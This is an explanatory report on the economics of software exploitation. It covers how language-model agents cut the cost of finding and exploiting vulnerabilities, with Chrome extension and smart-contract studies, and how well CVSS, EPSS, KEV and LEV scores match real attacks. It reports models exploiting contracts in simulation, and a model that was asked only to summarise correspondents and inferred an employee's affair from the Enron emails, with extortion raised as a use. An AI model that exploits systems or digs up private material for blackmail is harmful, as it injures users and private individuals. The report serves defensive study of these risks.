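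Cheap exploitation could make CVSS severity a better guide to some vulnerabilities and a worse guide to others, depending on whether the cost of writing exploits or the cost of handling each target falls. A and B could easily have the same Base score, since the formula ignores most of the work of writing an exploit. While exploits are expensive, the equal scores are misleading, because attackers use A and leave B alone. Cheap exploits make the equal scores more accurate. If C's low value reflects modest damage, it scores lower than A and B, even though attackers who can handle targets cheaply now want it most, because the score doesn't reflect its 60,000 targets.

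The attacker's gain also differs from the victim's damage. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or at most 18 cents each. A vulnerability that gives full control of a home computer can have a Critical score and still be worth very little per machine to an attacker.

### Where language models enter the equation

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the same equation and argue that language models change both sides of it. On the cost side, they expect attackers to move into the many programs that have few users. Human attackers have mostly left these programs alone because attacking one with 10,000 users does not cost 1,000 times less than attacking one with 10 million.

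They tested this on 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 of them as vulnerable. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity vulnerability.

Carlini and colleagues thought the $270 cost was too expensive for an attacker, because companies with millions of users paid outside researchers an average of only $501 for reporting similar flaws. The $270 also excludes the time people spent checking the reports, and the model couldn't build the exploits itself. Only one of the developers they contacted replied, so small programs may stay vulnerable long after somebody finds the problem.

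Researchers also expect attackers to earn more by tailoring extortion to each victim. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands payment to restore them, so people with backups can refuse. A language model could instead read each victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. In a public archive of emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, though the researchers had only asked it to describe the people he wrote to. Processing the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, which is expensive for a mass attack but cheap for blackmail. In terms of Herley's distinction, an attack that used to need a person's attention for every victim would begin to scale, and fewer people would be protected by the effort it takes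 to target them.

A language model's mistakes do less harm to an attacker than to most other users. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. These failures only lower p in the inequality.

Carlini and colleagues made their case for the long tail partly because models in early 2025 were poor at attacking popular, well-defended software. Models have since improved, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can build complete exploits for some of the most widely used programs. The example's fifty-fold fall in cost is also plausible, at least for the part spent on model fees. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price, was better than GPT-4 at finding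 passwords in the Enron emails.

### Smart contracts, where researchers can count the profit

For most software, v is a guess. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money, are an exception. Their code and balances are public, and a thief who exploits a contract takes the money directly. So researchers can copy the blockchain's state at a past moment, run the theft on the copy and see how much it would have earned.

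*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested six language models on 36 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2021 and 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro, the most expensive model, cost an average of $3.59 per attempt and succeeded 54% of the time, while the cheapest models cost a few cents per attempt and succeeded about 15% to 18% of the time. Together, the models exploited 26 of the contracts for $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from one contract.

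Those figures leave out the search for targets, because the researchers already knew that every contract was vulnerable. A thief would have to scan many sound contracts to find a weak one. Gervais and Zhou therefore calculated the expected payoff per scan as ρ × V / 2 − c, where ρ is the share of contracts that are exploitable, V the value of an exploit and c the cost of a scan. They halve the value because they assume that an attacker and a defender with the same tool are equally likely to reach the vulnerability first. At $3 per scan and one exploitable contract in 1,000, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000. At one in 100,000, it has to be worth $600,000. Herley thought that the rarity of good targets protected most internet users. That rarity still protects contracts, but much less as scans get cheaper.

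A defender who earns a 10% bounty for reporting the vulnerability needs an exploit worth $60,000 to break even. Gervais and Zhou conclude that defenders may be unable to afford to compete with attackers. This is a serious problem for freelance researchers, but much less of one for a contract's owner, who stands to lose the full value, knows exactly which code to scan and can scan it before anyone puts money into the contract. It is unclear whether owners will do this.

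Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), in a project run by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, then ran two models in simulation on 2,849 recently deployed contracts. None of the contracts had known vulnerabilities, and each had at least $1,000 available to trade. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found exploits in two contracts, worth $3,694 in total, for an average net profit of $109 per exploit. It succeeded on about one contract in 1,400, close to the rate that Gervais and Zhou had assumed.

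The profit depended on only two finds. The larger was worth about $2,500, so missing it would have turned the exercise into a loss of about $2,300. The $3,476 cost also covers only model fees. However, a real attacker exploited the other contract four days after the agents found it, so someone thought it worth taking. The researchers regard their cost as a rough upper bound because they used only simple filters to choose the contracts. Fees were also falling, as the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. At one-fiftieth of the cost, the same search would come to about $70, and nearly all of the $3,694 would be profit.

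Later models earn much more, though on contracts that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberChainBench* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The best agents scored much higher on exploiting contracts (43.7%) than on patching them (23.4%).

Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take $35 million from 12 contracts that attackers robbed in 2026, and that the revenue of successive Claude models was doubling about every 0.7 months. The doubling time deserves little weight. In the 2025 version of this test, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so a model's total can jump when it exploits one more high-value contract.

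Xiao and colleagues also compared the losses from 48 robberies in 2025 with several measures of the complexity of each contract's code, and found negligible correlations, between −0.02 and −0.10. The loss seemed to depend on how much money the contract held, which fits the idea that value matters more than difficulty when attackers can get at the money directly. But complicated code isn't necessarily hard to attack, and the comparison leaves out contracts that nobody managed to rob.

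### Costs that may not fall

Smart contracts are close to the best case for a thief because a successful attack yields money directly. A criminal who breaks into an office computer still has to turn the access into cash. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit, not by how many passwords they could steal. Ransomware and cryptocurrency have since made it easier to collect money, but doing so still has a cost.

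Suppose that, in the example, $3 of the $5 spent on each target pays for human work that agents don't make cheaper, and everything else still becomes 50 times cheaper. Then A earns $93,820 and B earns $90,920, but C loses $32,500. The difficult vulnerability still becomes attractive, while the low-value targets are still not worth attacking. If AI mainly lowers the cost of writing exploits, the greatest concern is vulnerabilities whose difficulty used to deter attackers. Small, obscure targets become a concern only if agents also take over the work that follows a break-in, as Carlini and colleagues expect.

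The models also leave out the risk of arrest. An attacker who sees a 1% chance of a prison sentence, and would pay $1 million to avoid one, faces an expected cost of $10,000 per campaign however cheap the software gets. That would rule out thefts as small as the two Xiao and colleagues simulated, unless the thief felt safely anonymous. This expected cost may rise as attacks spread because, as Herley notes, an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide. These studies don't measure how much the risk deters attackers.

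Attackers don't carry out every profitable attack, because their time is limited and they take the best opportunities first. They already have plenty of these, since large organisations never finish patching and easy vulnerabilities last a long time. An attacker who can still use an easy vulnerability has little reason to bother with a harder one.

That reason gets stronger as owners patch A. Suppose A and B are in the same product and some owners have fixed only A. At the original costs, an attacker would need 3,334 vulnerable machines to recover the cost of exploiting B, and only 2,000 exist. At a fiftieth of the cost, the attacker needs 61. Owners who fixed the easy vulnerability and put off the difficult one would therefore have been safe from a profit-seeking attacker before, but would now be worth attacking once they had 61 machines between them.

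## How well severity scores matched exploitation by human attackers

The economic models predict that cheap exploits will change which vulnerabilities attackers choose. To tell whether that has happened, researchers need to know how closely severity scores matched the choices of human attackers. Several teams have measured this, using different versions of the score and different records of exploitation. Vulnerabilities with higher scores were more likely to be attacked, but the difference was small except near the top of the scale.

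### A design borrowed from medicine

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, compared how often high CVSS scores occurred in two groups of vulnerabilities. The first group had been exploited by attackers, and the second was drawn at random from public lists, matched to resemble the first. Researchers used the same case-control design in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing how many lung cancer patients had smoked with how many similar people had. Without the matching, a difference between the groups of vulnerabilities could come from the age of the software or how common it is.

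Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, an earlier version of the study, describe the data. The NVD supplied 49,599 vulnerabilities, and Symantec had seen attackers use 1,277. The scores came from version 2 of CVSS, and a simple count shows how they related to the attacks:

| Version 2 score | Vulnerabilities | Exploited, according to Symantec | Share exploited |
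|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or higher | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The top severity band is clearly more dangerous than the other two, but the middle band is barely more dangerous than the bottom one. Allodi and Massacci treated any score of 6 or higher as a warning. This rule flagged 79% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but also more than half of the unexploited ones.

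The 2013 version estimated that choosing what to patch by score alone would reduce risk by about 3%. Also considering whether somebody had published exploit code or criminals were selling an exploit could raise the reduction to as much as 60%.

The black-market data consisted of 114 vulnerabilities from more than 90 exploit kits, which are packages that criminals install on a website to try several exploits on each visitor. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of these vulnerabilities, compared with 4% of those that had public exploit code but weren't in any kit, and 2% of the rest of the NVD. Researchers often publish exploit code to prove a point or earn a bounty, so public code is much weaker evidence of criminal interest than inclusion in a kit that criminals pay for.

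These figures describe attacks from more than a decade ago, and Symantec's records leave out skilled attackers who target one particular company. The 3% may also slightly understate CVSS's predictive value, because Allodi and Massacci matched their controls partly on characteristics taken from the CVSS sub-scores. Massacci writes on a University of Trento page that the research influenced CVSS version 3, which FIRST released in 2015.

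### The "7 or higher" rule

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested the common rule of fixing every vulnerability scored 7.0 or higher. About 192,000 vulnerabilities had been published as of 1 December 2022, and sensors around the world detected attempts to exploit almost 8,000 of them in the next 30 days. A defender following the rule would have fixed about 110,000 vulnerabilities, or 58.1% of the total, including 82.1% of those targeted. About 6% of the defender's fixes would have been for targeted vulnerabilities.

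The rule covered 82% of the exploited vulnerabilities, well above the 45–65% that Roytman and Jacobs gave in 2019. But it selected 58.1% of the catalogue, and choosing that many at random would cover about 58% of the exploited vulnerabilities, so the rule did only about 1.4 times as well as chance.

Jacobs and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 9.1 reduced coverage to 33.5%, while efficiency was still only 6.1%. Some cruder rules were more efficient. Fixing every vulnerability that lets an attacker run code, which is 17% of the catalogue, gave 48% coverage and 11.4% efficiency. Fixing only those with a module in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems, gave 60.5% efficiency but 14.9% coverage. As in the older study, a usable exploit was much better evidence of danger than a high score.

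According to Empirical Security, vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 9.8 or higher make up 10% of the catalogue and 30% of the exploited ones, and those scored 9.9 or higher make up 2.3% and 9.5%. The company has a commercial interest in making CVSS look bad, but these figures are fairly favourable to CVSS, since the two groups contain about three and four times as many exploited vulnerabilities as random selections of the same size would.

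### The newest figures

The most recent test, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), is closer to the situation of a team with limited time, because it measures what the team would catch if it could examine only 5% of new vulnerabilities. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed each score as it stood 30 days after publication, ranked the vulnerabilities, then checked which ones CISA added to its KEV catalog in the following 180 days.

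Of the 38,368 candidate vulnerabilities published between mid-March and the end of December 2025, CISA later listed 40 as exploited. The 5% with the highest CVSS scores included five of the 40, and the 5% with the highest EPSS scores included 16. A random 5% would be expected to include two. CISA later listed only 11 vulnerabilities from the first quarter of 2026, of which the top 5% by CVSS included four and the top 5% by EPSS included three.

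Ties make the CVSS results unreliable. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, but the list had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest. Other ways of choosing would have caught three to nine of the 40, and one to five of the 11 in 2026. The score therefore decided only a small part of the list, and a team that works this way is mostly following whatever order its software uses for equal scores.

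The test also leaves out the fastest attacks. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 vulnerabilities by day 30, more than twice as many as it listed in the next 180 days, and the researchers excluded them because their listings had already happened. A severity score is most useful in those first days, when little else is known. When the researchers moved the decision to day 7, the top 5% by CVSS included 14 of 60 later listings and the top 5% by EPSS included 23. The CVSS figure was nearly five times what a random 5% would be expected to include.

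### Different systems, different lists

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four measures agreed on the 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly patch releases from April to July 2024. Two were Microsoft's own CVSS scores and the published EPSS forecasts. For the third, a security team answered the SSVC questions three times, assuming low, medium and high stakes for the organisation. The fourth was the Exploitability Index, a neural-network tool that two of the researchers had developed. It is unrelated to Microsoft's index of the same name.

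When each system's output was sorted into bands, every pair of systems had a Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03. Kappa is 1 if two systems always choose the same band and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

That number exaggerates the disagreement between CVSS and EPSS. More than half of the 600 vulnerabilities had CVSS scores of 7 or higher, while most EPSS forecasts are close to zero. The two would therefore seldom place a vulnerability in the same band, even if they ranked them all in the same order. Rank correlations, which compare only the order, showed a weak to moderate relationship.

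The top of each list is more important to a defender, and there the four systems do disagree. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four, even though the researchers lengthened each list to include ties, which made overlap more likely. With ties included, the CVSS "top 20" had 198 vulnerabilities, a third of everything Microsoft had patched. Under SSVC's high-stakes assumptions, the top 20 had 279.

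Of the 600 vulnerabilities, 13 were in the KEV catalog, and 12 of those had a CVSS score of 7 or higher. More than half of the 600 scored that high, so a random selection of the same size would include about seven of the 13 on average. Thirteen cases are too few to say how much better than chance the score was.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a simplified model of the industrial network hit by the December 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which cut off power to as many as 225,000 customers. It compared CVSS, EPSS and SSVC with IronMiner on 659 vulnerability records. IronMiner is a proprietary score from Lockheed Martin, where several of the researchers work.

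EPSS, extended to a one-year forecast, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner. Their agreement is not very surprising, because Lockheed Martin designed IronMiner to predict which vulnerabilities are in the KEV catalog, and EPSS also learns from evidence of exploitation. Each was only moderately correlated with CVSS. SSVC had little in common with any of them. It put 621 of the 659 records in its least urgent category, so there was hardly any ranking to compare.

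For the 113 vulnerabilities with complete scores in both CVSS version 2 and version 3, the average score was 6.37 in version 2 and 7.55 in version 3, and one vulnerability's score differed by 5.7 points. The higher scores in version 3 probably explain part of the increase in the coverage of the "7 or higher" rule after 2019, since a general rise in scores would move more vulnerabilities of every kind over the threshold, including exploited ones.

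These results don't show which system is right, because Hellsten and colleagues compared scores with one another and not with attacks. They also point out that two systems can disagree because they measure different things. In practice, a defender's choice of system largely determines which vulnerabilities get fixed first.

### What the records of exploitation miss

Coverage and efficiency both depend on knowing which vulnerabilities attackers used, and nobody has a complete list. Most of the sensors that Jacobs and colleagues relied on detect an exploit only if someone has written a signature, a pattern that identifies it. Sensors also tend to be placed where a company's network meets the internet, so they miss most attacks on medical devices, factory equipment and cars. For example, the researchers would not expect their data to show exploitation of CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the remote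 keyless entry of some car models, even if thieves used it often.

This bias probably makes CVSS look better than it is. The formula gives the most points to vulnerabilities that attackers can reach over a network, which the sensors also detect best. Security companies may add to the bias if they write signatures for Critical vulnerabilities first, because attackers could exploit a low-scoring one for a long time before anyone noticed. That seems likely, but none of these studies measures how often it happens.

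Other errors inflate the count of exploited vulnerabilities. The sensors record any exploitation attempt, even if it fails or targets a machine without the vulnerability. Their records also don't distinguish criminals from researchers scanning the internet. Jacobs and colleagues believe harmless activity is a small part of the total, but they have no reliable way to check.

Measured efficiency can change by almost a factor of ten depending on what counts as exploitation. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) relied on vendors' reports of exploitation and measured an efficiency of 0.5% for prioritising by CVSS and 4.9% for EPSS, whereas earlier research had found 3.9% and 45.5%. The KEV catalog is also very incomplete, with only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities for which sensors detected exploitation attempts in December 2022. Comparing a prioritisation rule with random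 selection on the same data is therefore safer than comparing efficiency figures from different studies.

Scores can also change after publication, sometimes because attacks have shown what a vulnerability allows. A study that uses current scores then gives CVSS credit for what analysts learned from the attacks. Martinuz and Ceravolo therefore reconstructed the scores as they were at the time.

Scores can also fall after publication. CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 a week after its publication in December 2025, but by day 30 the NVD had assigned its own score of 8.8, which took the vulnerability out of the top 5%. CISA added it to the KEV catalog in March 2026.

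Defenders never used some of the scores in these studies, because researchers estimated them. More than a third of the vulnerabilities that Jacobs and colleagues examined were too old to have a version 3 score, so the researchers estimated one from the version 2 score. In tests on vulnerabilities that had both scores, the estimates matched every metric about 75% of the time.

### What can be said for the score

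FIRST usually defends CVSS by saying that it measures severity, not risk, so a weak link between its scores and how often exploitation happens is partly to be expected. Allodi points out in a doctoral thesis that people who use the Base score to measure risk are assuming that every vulnerability is equally likely to be exploited.

Coverage and efficiency also don't measure damage. Suppose that attackers exploit ten of the 100 vulnerabilities on one list, causing $20,000 in losses each, and four of the 100 on another, causing $200,000 each. The first list has higher efficiency (10% versus 4%), but fixing the second prevents $800,000 in losses instead of $200,000. If vulnerabilities with high CVSS scores are like those on the second list, fixing them first may be worthwhile despite the low efficiency. None of these studies recorded losses from attacks, so they can't show whether it is.

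Some evidence suggests that severity and attackers' preferences overlap. In the Symantec data, about 52% of the exploited vulnerabilities allowed a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of all vulnerabilities in the NVD. Attackers apparently prefer full control of a machine, which also raises the impact sub-score. Even so, 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities had a low impact sub-score.

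This defence is weaker for the exploitability half of the score, which is partly a proxy for the likelihood of exploitation, so it seems fair to test that half against what attackers did.

### How much room is left for an effect of AI

The results are easier to compare as multiples of what a lottery would achieve, which is coverage divided by the share of vulnerabilities selected:

| Rule | Study | Share selected | Coverage | Multiple of chance |
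|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 score of 6 or higher | Allodi and Massacci | 56% | 79% | 1.4 |
| Version 3 score of 7 or higher | Jacobs and colleagues | 58% | 82% | 1.4 |
| Score of 9.8 or higher | Empirical Security | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Top 5% after 30 days, 2025 | Martinuz and Ceravolo | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, though the data are about a decade apart and come from different sensors and CVSS versions. Both sets of attacks took place before AI agents could write many exploits, so much of the mismatch between severity and exploitation predates the agents.

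The same figures limit how much worse the "7 or higher" rule could get. If automated attackers ignored everything that the score measures, the rule's coverage would drop from about 82% to 58%, the same as choosing that many vulnerabilities at random. It would fall further only if attackers preferred low-scoring vulnerabilities, perhaps because defenders leave them unpatched for longer. Attackers who ignored what the score measures would reduce the coverage of "9.8 or higher" proportionally more, from 30% to 10%, so a real effect of AI should be easiest to see there.

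The newest data are too thin to show an AI effect. The top 5% of vulnerabilities by CVSS score included 36% of later KEV listings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 12.5% in 2025, which is the opposite of the change expected from an AI effect. But the 36% represents only four of 11 vulnerabilities, and a different way of breaking ties would have reduced the four to one. Some attackers in both periods may also have been using AI already, so even the 2025 figure is an imperfect baseline for human attackers.

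## Forecasting exploitation with EPSS

CVSS scores come from experts' judgements about severity and only loosely match attackers' choices of which vulnerabilities to exploit. EPSS, the 30-day forecast that FIRST publishes, is trained on records of attacks. It predicted human attackers' choices better than CVSS in most tests. It is less clear how well EPSS can predict the choices of attackers who use AI agents, because it is trained only on past attacks.

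### How the model works

The builders start with a record of which CVEs attackers tried to exploit, and when. For version 3 they took it from four organisations that monitor attacks: Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise. They then described every CVE with 1,477 variables, which Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, lists by kind:

| Input to version 3 | Variables |
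|---|---|
| Vendor of the product | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Keywords in the description | 147 |
| Labelled references | 17 |
| CVSS metrics | 15 |
| Presence in scanners and attack tools | 4 |
| Published exploit code (Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit) | 3 |
| Mentions on certain lists, including the KEV catalog | 3 |
| Discussion on Twitter | 3 |
| Age of the CVE | 1 |

Each vendor label applies only to that vendor's products, so three variables about exploit code can easily matter more than a thousand about vendors.

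The software builds decision trees from these data. Each tree sorts CVEs into groups with a series of questions, such as whether the Metasploit toolkit has a module for the vulnerability and whether the CVE is more than a year old, and gives each group a value. The software fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones, then adds up each CVE's values from all the trees. This technique, called gradient boosting, can learn combinations, for example that published exploit code matters more for a web server than for a drawing program.

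The sum of the trees' outputs is good for ranking CVEs but may be a poor estimate of the probability of exploitation, so the builders calibrate it. If attackers exploited only 7% of the CVEs that the trees scored at 10%, calibration lowers that 10% to 7%.

EPSS's developers collect new inputs every day and run the model on the whole catalogue of vulnerabilities. A score can rise sharply overnight when someone publishes an exploit, but the model's decision trees stay the same until the next version. Martinuz and Ceravolo found the same model identifier on every daily file they used, from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

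Outsiders can't inspect the model, so they can only test its scores. Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST publishes its general methods and results but not the underlying data or code. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group whose researchers criticised the CVSS formula, complains that even most members of the EPSS working group can't access them.

### Five versions

Version 1 had 16 variables because its designers wanted it to run in a spreadsheet. They began publishing daily scores in January 2021. Version 2 replaced the spreadsheet with machine learning and more than 1,000 variables in March 2022, and version 3 followed a year later. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over the next two years. Version 4, released in March 2025, added data on attacks detected by software on individual computers and by malware analysis, which brought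 the number of vulnerabilities observed being exploited to about 12,000 a month.

At that release, Empirical Security compared EPSS with a rule of fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The rule selected 50.7% of CVEs, including 74.6% of those exploited in the next 30 days, with an efficiency of about 6%. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of CVEs, with an efficiency of 47%. EPSS was about 12 times as efficient as selecting CVEs at random, compared with 1.5 times for the CVSS rule.

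FIRST began publishing version 5 of EPSS on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security, it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4. On this measure, a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

The company doesn't name the measure, but its description fits average precision, also known as the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is the average of the list's efficiency at each exploited vulnerability, counting from the top of the ranking. If attackers exploit two vulnerabilities out of ten and the model ranks them first and fourth, the efficiencies are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. A random order scores roughly the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited, here about one in 40.

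A model scores well on this measure if it gets the top of the list right, which suits defenders with limited time. The measure doesn't account for calibration or how much damage an attack does. A correct prediction also counts the same whether attackers have used the vulnerability every month for ten years or first used it last week. Continued exploitation of old vulnerabilities is much easier to predict, and it is common. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities published more than ten years ago.

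Some of version 5's lead may come from more recent training data, since version 3 also lost accuracy with age. The announcement attributes the improvement to better modelling, better data and better recognition of exploit code, but gives no figure for how much each contributed.

Empirical Security also sells a commercial model, Foundation, which adds live attack data and hourly updates. In *Empirical Foundation*, the company says that more than 100 vendors use its models, that EPSS is "the floor", and that EPSS ignores real-time exploitation data. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present EPSS as very good but not good enough.

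### Tests by outsiders

Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatLens*, used the same kind of measure on a harder problem. Each week they ranked vulnerabilities that were not yet in CISA's KEV catalog and checked which ones CISA added in the next 30 days. Of their test cases, 2.5% were positive, so random guessing would again score about 0.025. EPSS scored 0.080 and CVSS 0.065.

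This result is consistent with 0.514, because CISA lists only a small part of what sensors detect, and the builders trained EPSS to predict sensor detections. Still, the gap suggests that much of the builders' figure comes from vulnerabilities attackers were already using. Newly dangerous ones, which defenders most want to know about, are far harder to identify.

Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues also trained their own models on public evidence. A simple model combining EPSS with CVSS, security advisories, exploit code and vulnerability age ranked 80.0% of upcoming KEV entries in its weekly top 20, compared with 24.7% for EPSS and 19.3% for CVSS. Removing EPSS from the inputs lowered this only to 77.3%. The comparison favours the new model because it was trained specifically to predict KEV listings. It also had only about 510 candidates to rank in a typical week, because the researchers included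 only a sample of the unlisted vulnerabilities. Still, the result shows that public evidence could have given more warning than EPSS did.

The fixed-budget test by Martinuz and Ceravolo is the most realistic about workload. When a team could examine 5% of new vulnerabilities 30 days after publication, EPSS clearly beat CVSS for 2025 and roughly tied with it for early 2026. Other budgets gave these results:

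| Share examined | CVSS, 2025 (of 40) | EPSS, 2025 (of 40) | CVSS, early 2026 (of 11) | EPSS, early 2026 (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

At the 5% budget in 2025, the team would have examined 120 vulnerabilities for each one that CISA later listed if it followed EPSS, and 384 if it followed CVSS. The EPSS and CVSS lists each had 1,919 entries and shared only 268, but together they missed 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities that CISA later listed.

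The EPSS advantage was smaller early on. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that CISA listed between 8 and 30 days after publication in 2025, the two scores as of day 7 each caught ten. EPSS often has little data on a vulnerability a week after publication.

*Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS* (Pinto, 2026) tested the first EPSS score of 31,779 vulnerabilities published in 2024, 156 of which CISA listed in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Of the 44 with a first score above 0.5%, 28 were in the catalog, an efficiency of 64%, but this rule missed the other 128 listed vulnerabilities. Selecting every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher caught 64 of the 156 but required selecting 2,714. Adding the EPSS rule selected 25 more, 20 of which were in the catalog. The 64% efficiency may overstate how well EPSS predicts exploitation, because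 the KEV catalog is itself an EPSS input and CISA had listed 40 of the 156 before they had any EPSS score.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* tested a combination of all three measures on 28,377 vulnerabilities published between April 2022 and April 2023. Its rule selects a vulnerability if it is in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and then drops it if its CVSS score is below 7.0. Security vendors had reported attacks on 90 of the vulnerabilities:

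| Rule | Exploited ones caught (of 90) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 81 | 0.5% |
| EPSS 8.8% or higher | 44 | 4.9% |
| In the KEV catalog | 78 | 74.3% |
| The combined rule | 77 | 9.1% |

The combined rule is an 18-fold improvement in efficiency over CVSS, as the study reports, but the KEV catalog alone caught one more vulnerability than the combined rule with about an eighth of the work. The study also attributes 48 additional catches to combining KEV and EPSS, but only KEV caught 41 of those and only EPSS caught the other seven. A team already using KEV would therefore gain seven catches by adding EPSS, then lose eight by applying the CVSS filter.

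This is a poor test of forecasting, though, because the researchers used EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, which are forecasts for May, to find vulnerabilities that vendors had reported as exploited during the previous 13 months. CISA and the vendors probably learn of many of the same attacks, too. Jacobs and colleagues, who measured exploitation with sensors, found that EPSS has far greater coverage than the KEV catalog.

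### EPSS at the moment of KEV listing

Several critics have looked up the EPSS scores of vulnerabilities just before CISA listed them. Parla examined 90 with CVSS scores of 9.0 or higher that CISA added between March 2023 and July 2024. Of the 57 published in 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before listing, mostly in single digits. EPSS did much better on older vulnerabilities, but its high scores sometimes came years after attackers had exploited them. A flaw in the data-processing program Apache Flink had a 90% score for more than a year before CISA listed it in May 2024, but attackers had already used it widely in the winter of 2020–21.

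Sergey Gordeychik, who runs the Russian security company CyberOK, repeated the exercise with all 245 vulnerabilities that CISA added in 2025. On the day of listing, 42 of them had no EPSS score that he could find. He also counted how many of the 37,907 vulnerabilities from 2025 each threshold would have selected at the end of December:

| EPSS threshold | KEV additions at or above it | 2025 vulnerabilities at or above it |
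|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 132 (54%) | 8,663 (23%) |
| 1% | 78 (32%) | 1,078 (3%) |
| 10% | 55 (22%) | 360 (1%) |

His most striking case is MongoBleed (CVE-2025-14847), which had a score of 0.041% when CISA confirmed that attackers were using it.

These figures show that thresholds miss many exploited vulnerabilities, but they don't show that the probabilities are wrong. If 100,000 vulnerabilities each have a 0.04% chance of being exploited in the next month, about 40 of them will be exploited even though their scores were accurate. Looking only at exploited vulnerabilities leaves out the other 99,960, which also had low scores and weren't exploited. Gordeychik's table is also fairly favorable to EPSS. A threshold of 1% selects about 3% of vulnerabilities and 32% of KEV additions, roughly 11 times what random selection would capture, though the two percentages cover different sets of vulnerabilities.

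The criticism that EPSS scores rise too late is stronger. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* tracked 22 vulnerabilities around their KEV listing and found that all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing. The KEV catalog is an input to EPSS, so some of that rise probably came from CISA's announcement, which defenders could read for themselves.

EPSS sometimes gives useful early warning. The score of CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% by day 30, seven weeks before CISA listed it. In *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, Gordeychik (2026) studied 308 vulnerabilities that eventually became urgent. In 19% of cases, the score reached 30% or more before firm evidence appeared, with a median lead of 21 days.

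### NIST's backward-looking estimate

Because the KEV catalog is incomplete and EPSS looks only forward, neither tells a defender which unlisted vulnerabilities attackers have probably used already. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes an estimate of that probability, known as LEV, which it calculates from past EPSS scores. Roughly, it takes the forecast for each 30-day period since publication and works out the chance that at least one came true:

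LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A vulnerability with a 5% score in each of 12 periods would have a LEV of 46%. LEV could help estimate how many exploited vulnerabilities are missing from the KEV catalog and identify candidates to add.

LEV adds no new evidence about attacks, so it inherits every weakness of EPSS. A vulnerability that EPSS keeps at 0.04% for a year gets a LEV of 0.5%, even if attackers have often used it undetected. The formula also treats the periods as independent, so if EPSS overrates a vulnerability for a lasting reason, such as a popular vendor name, LEV counts the same error 12 times over the year. NIST itself says EPSS has "known inaccurate values".

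### Can it follow automated attackers?

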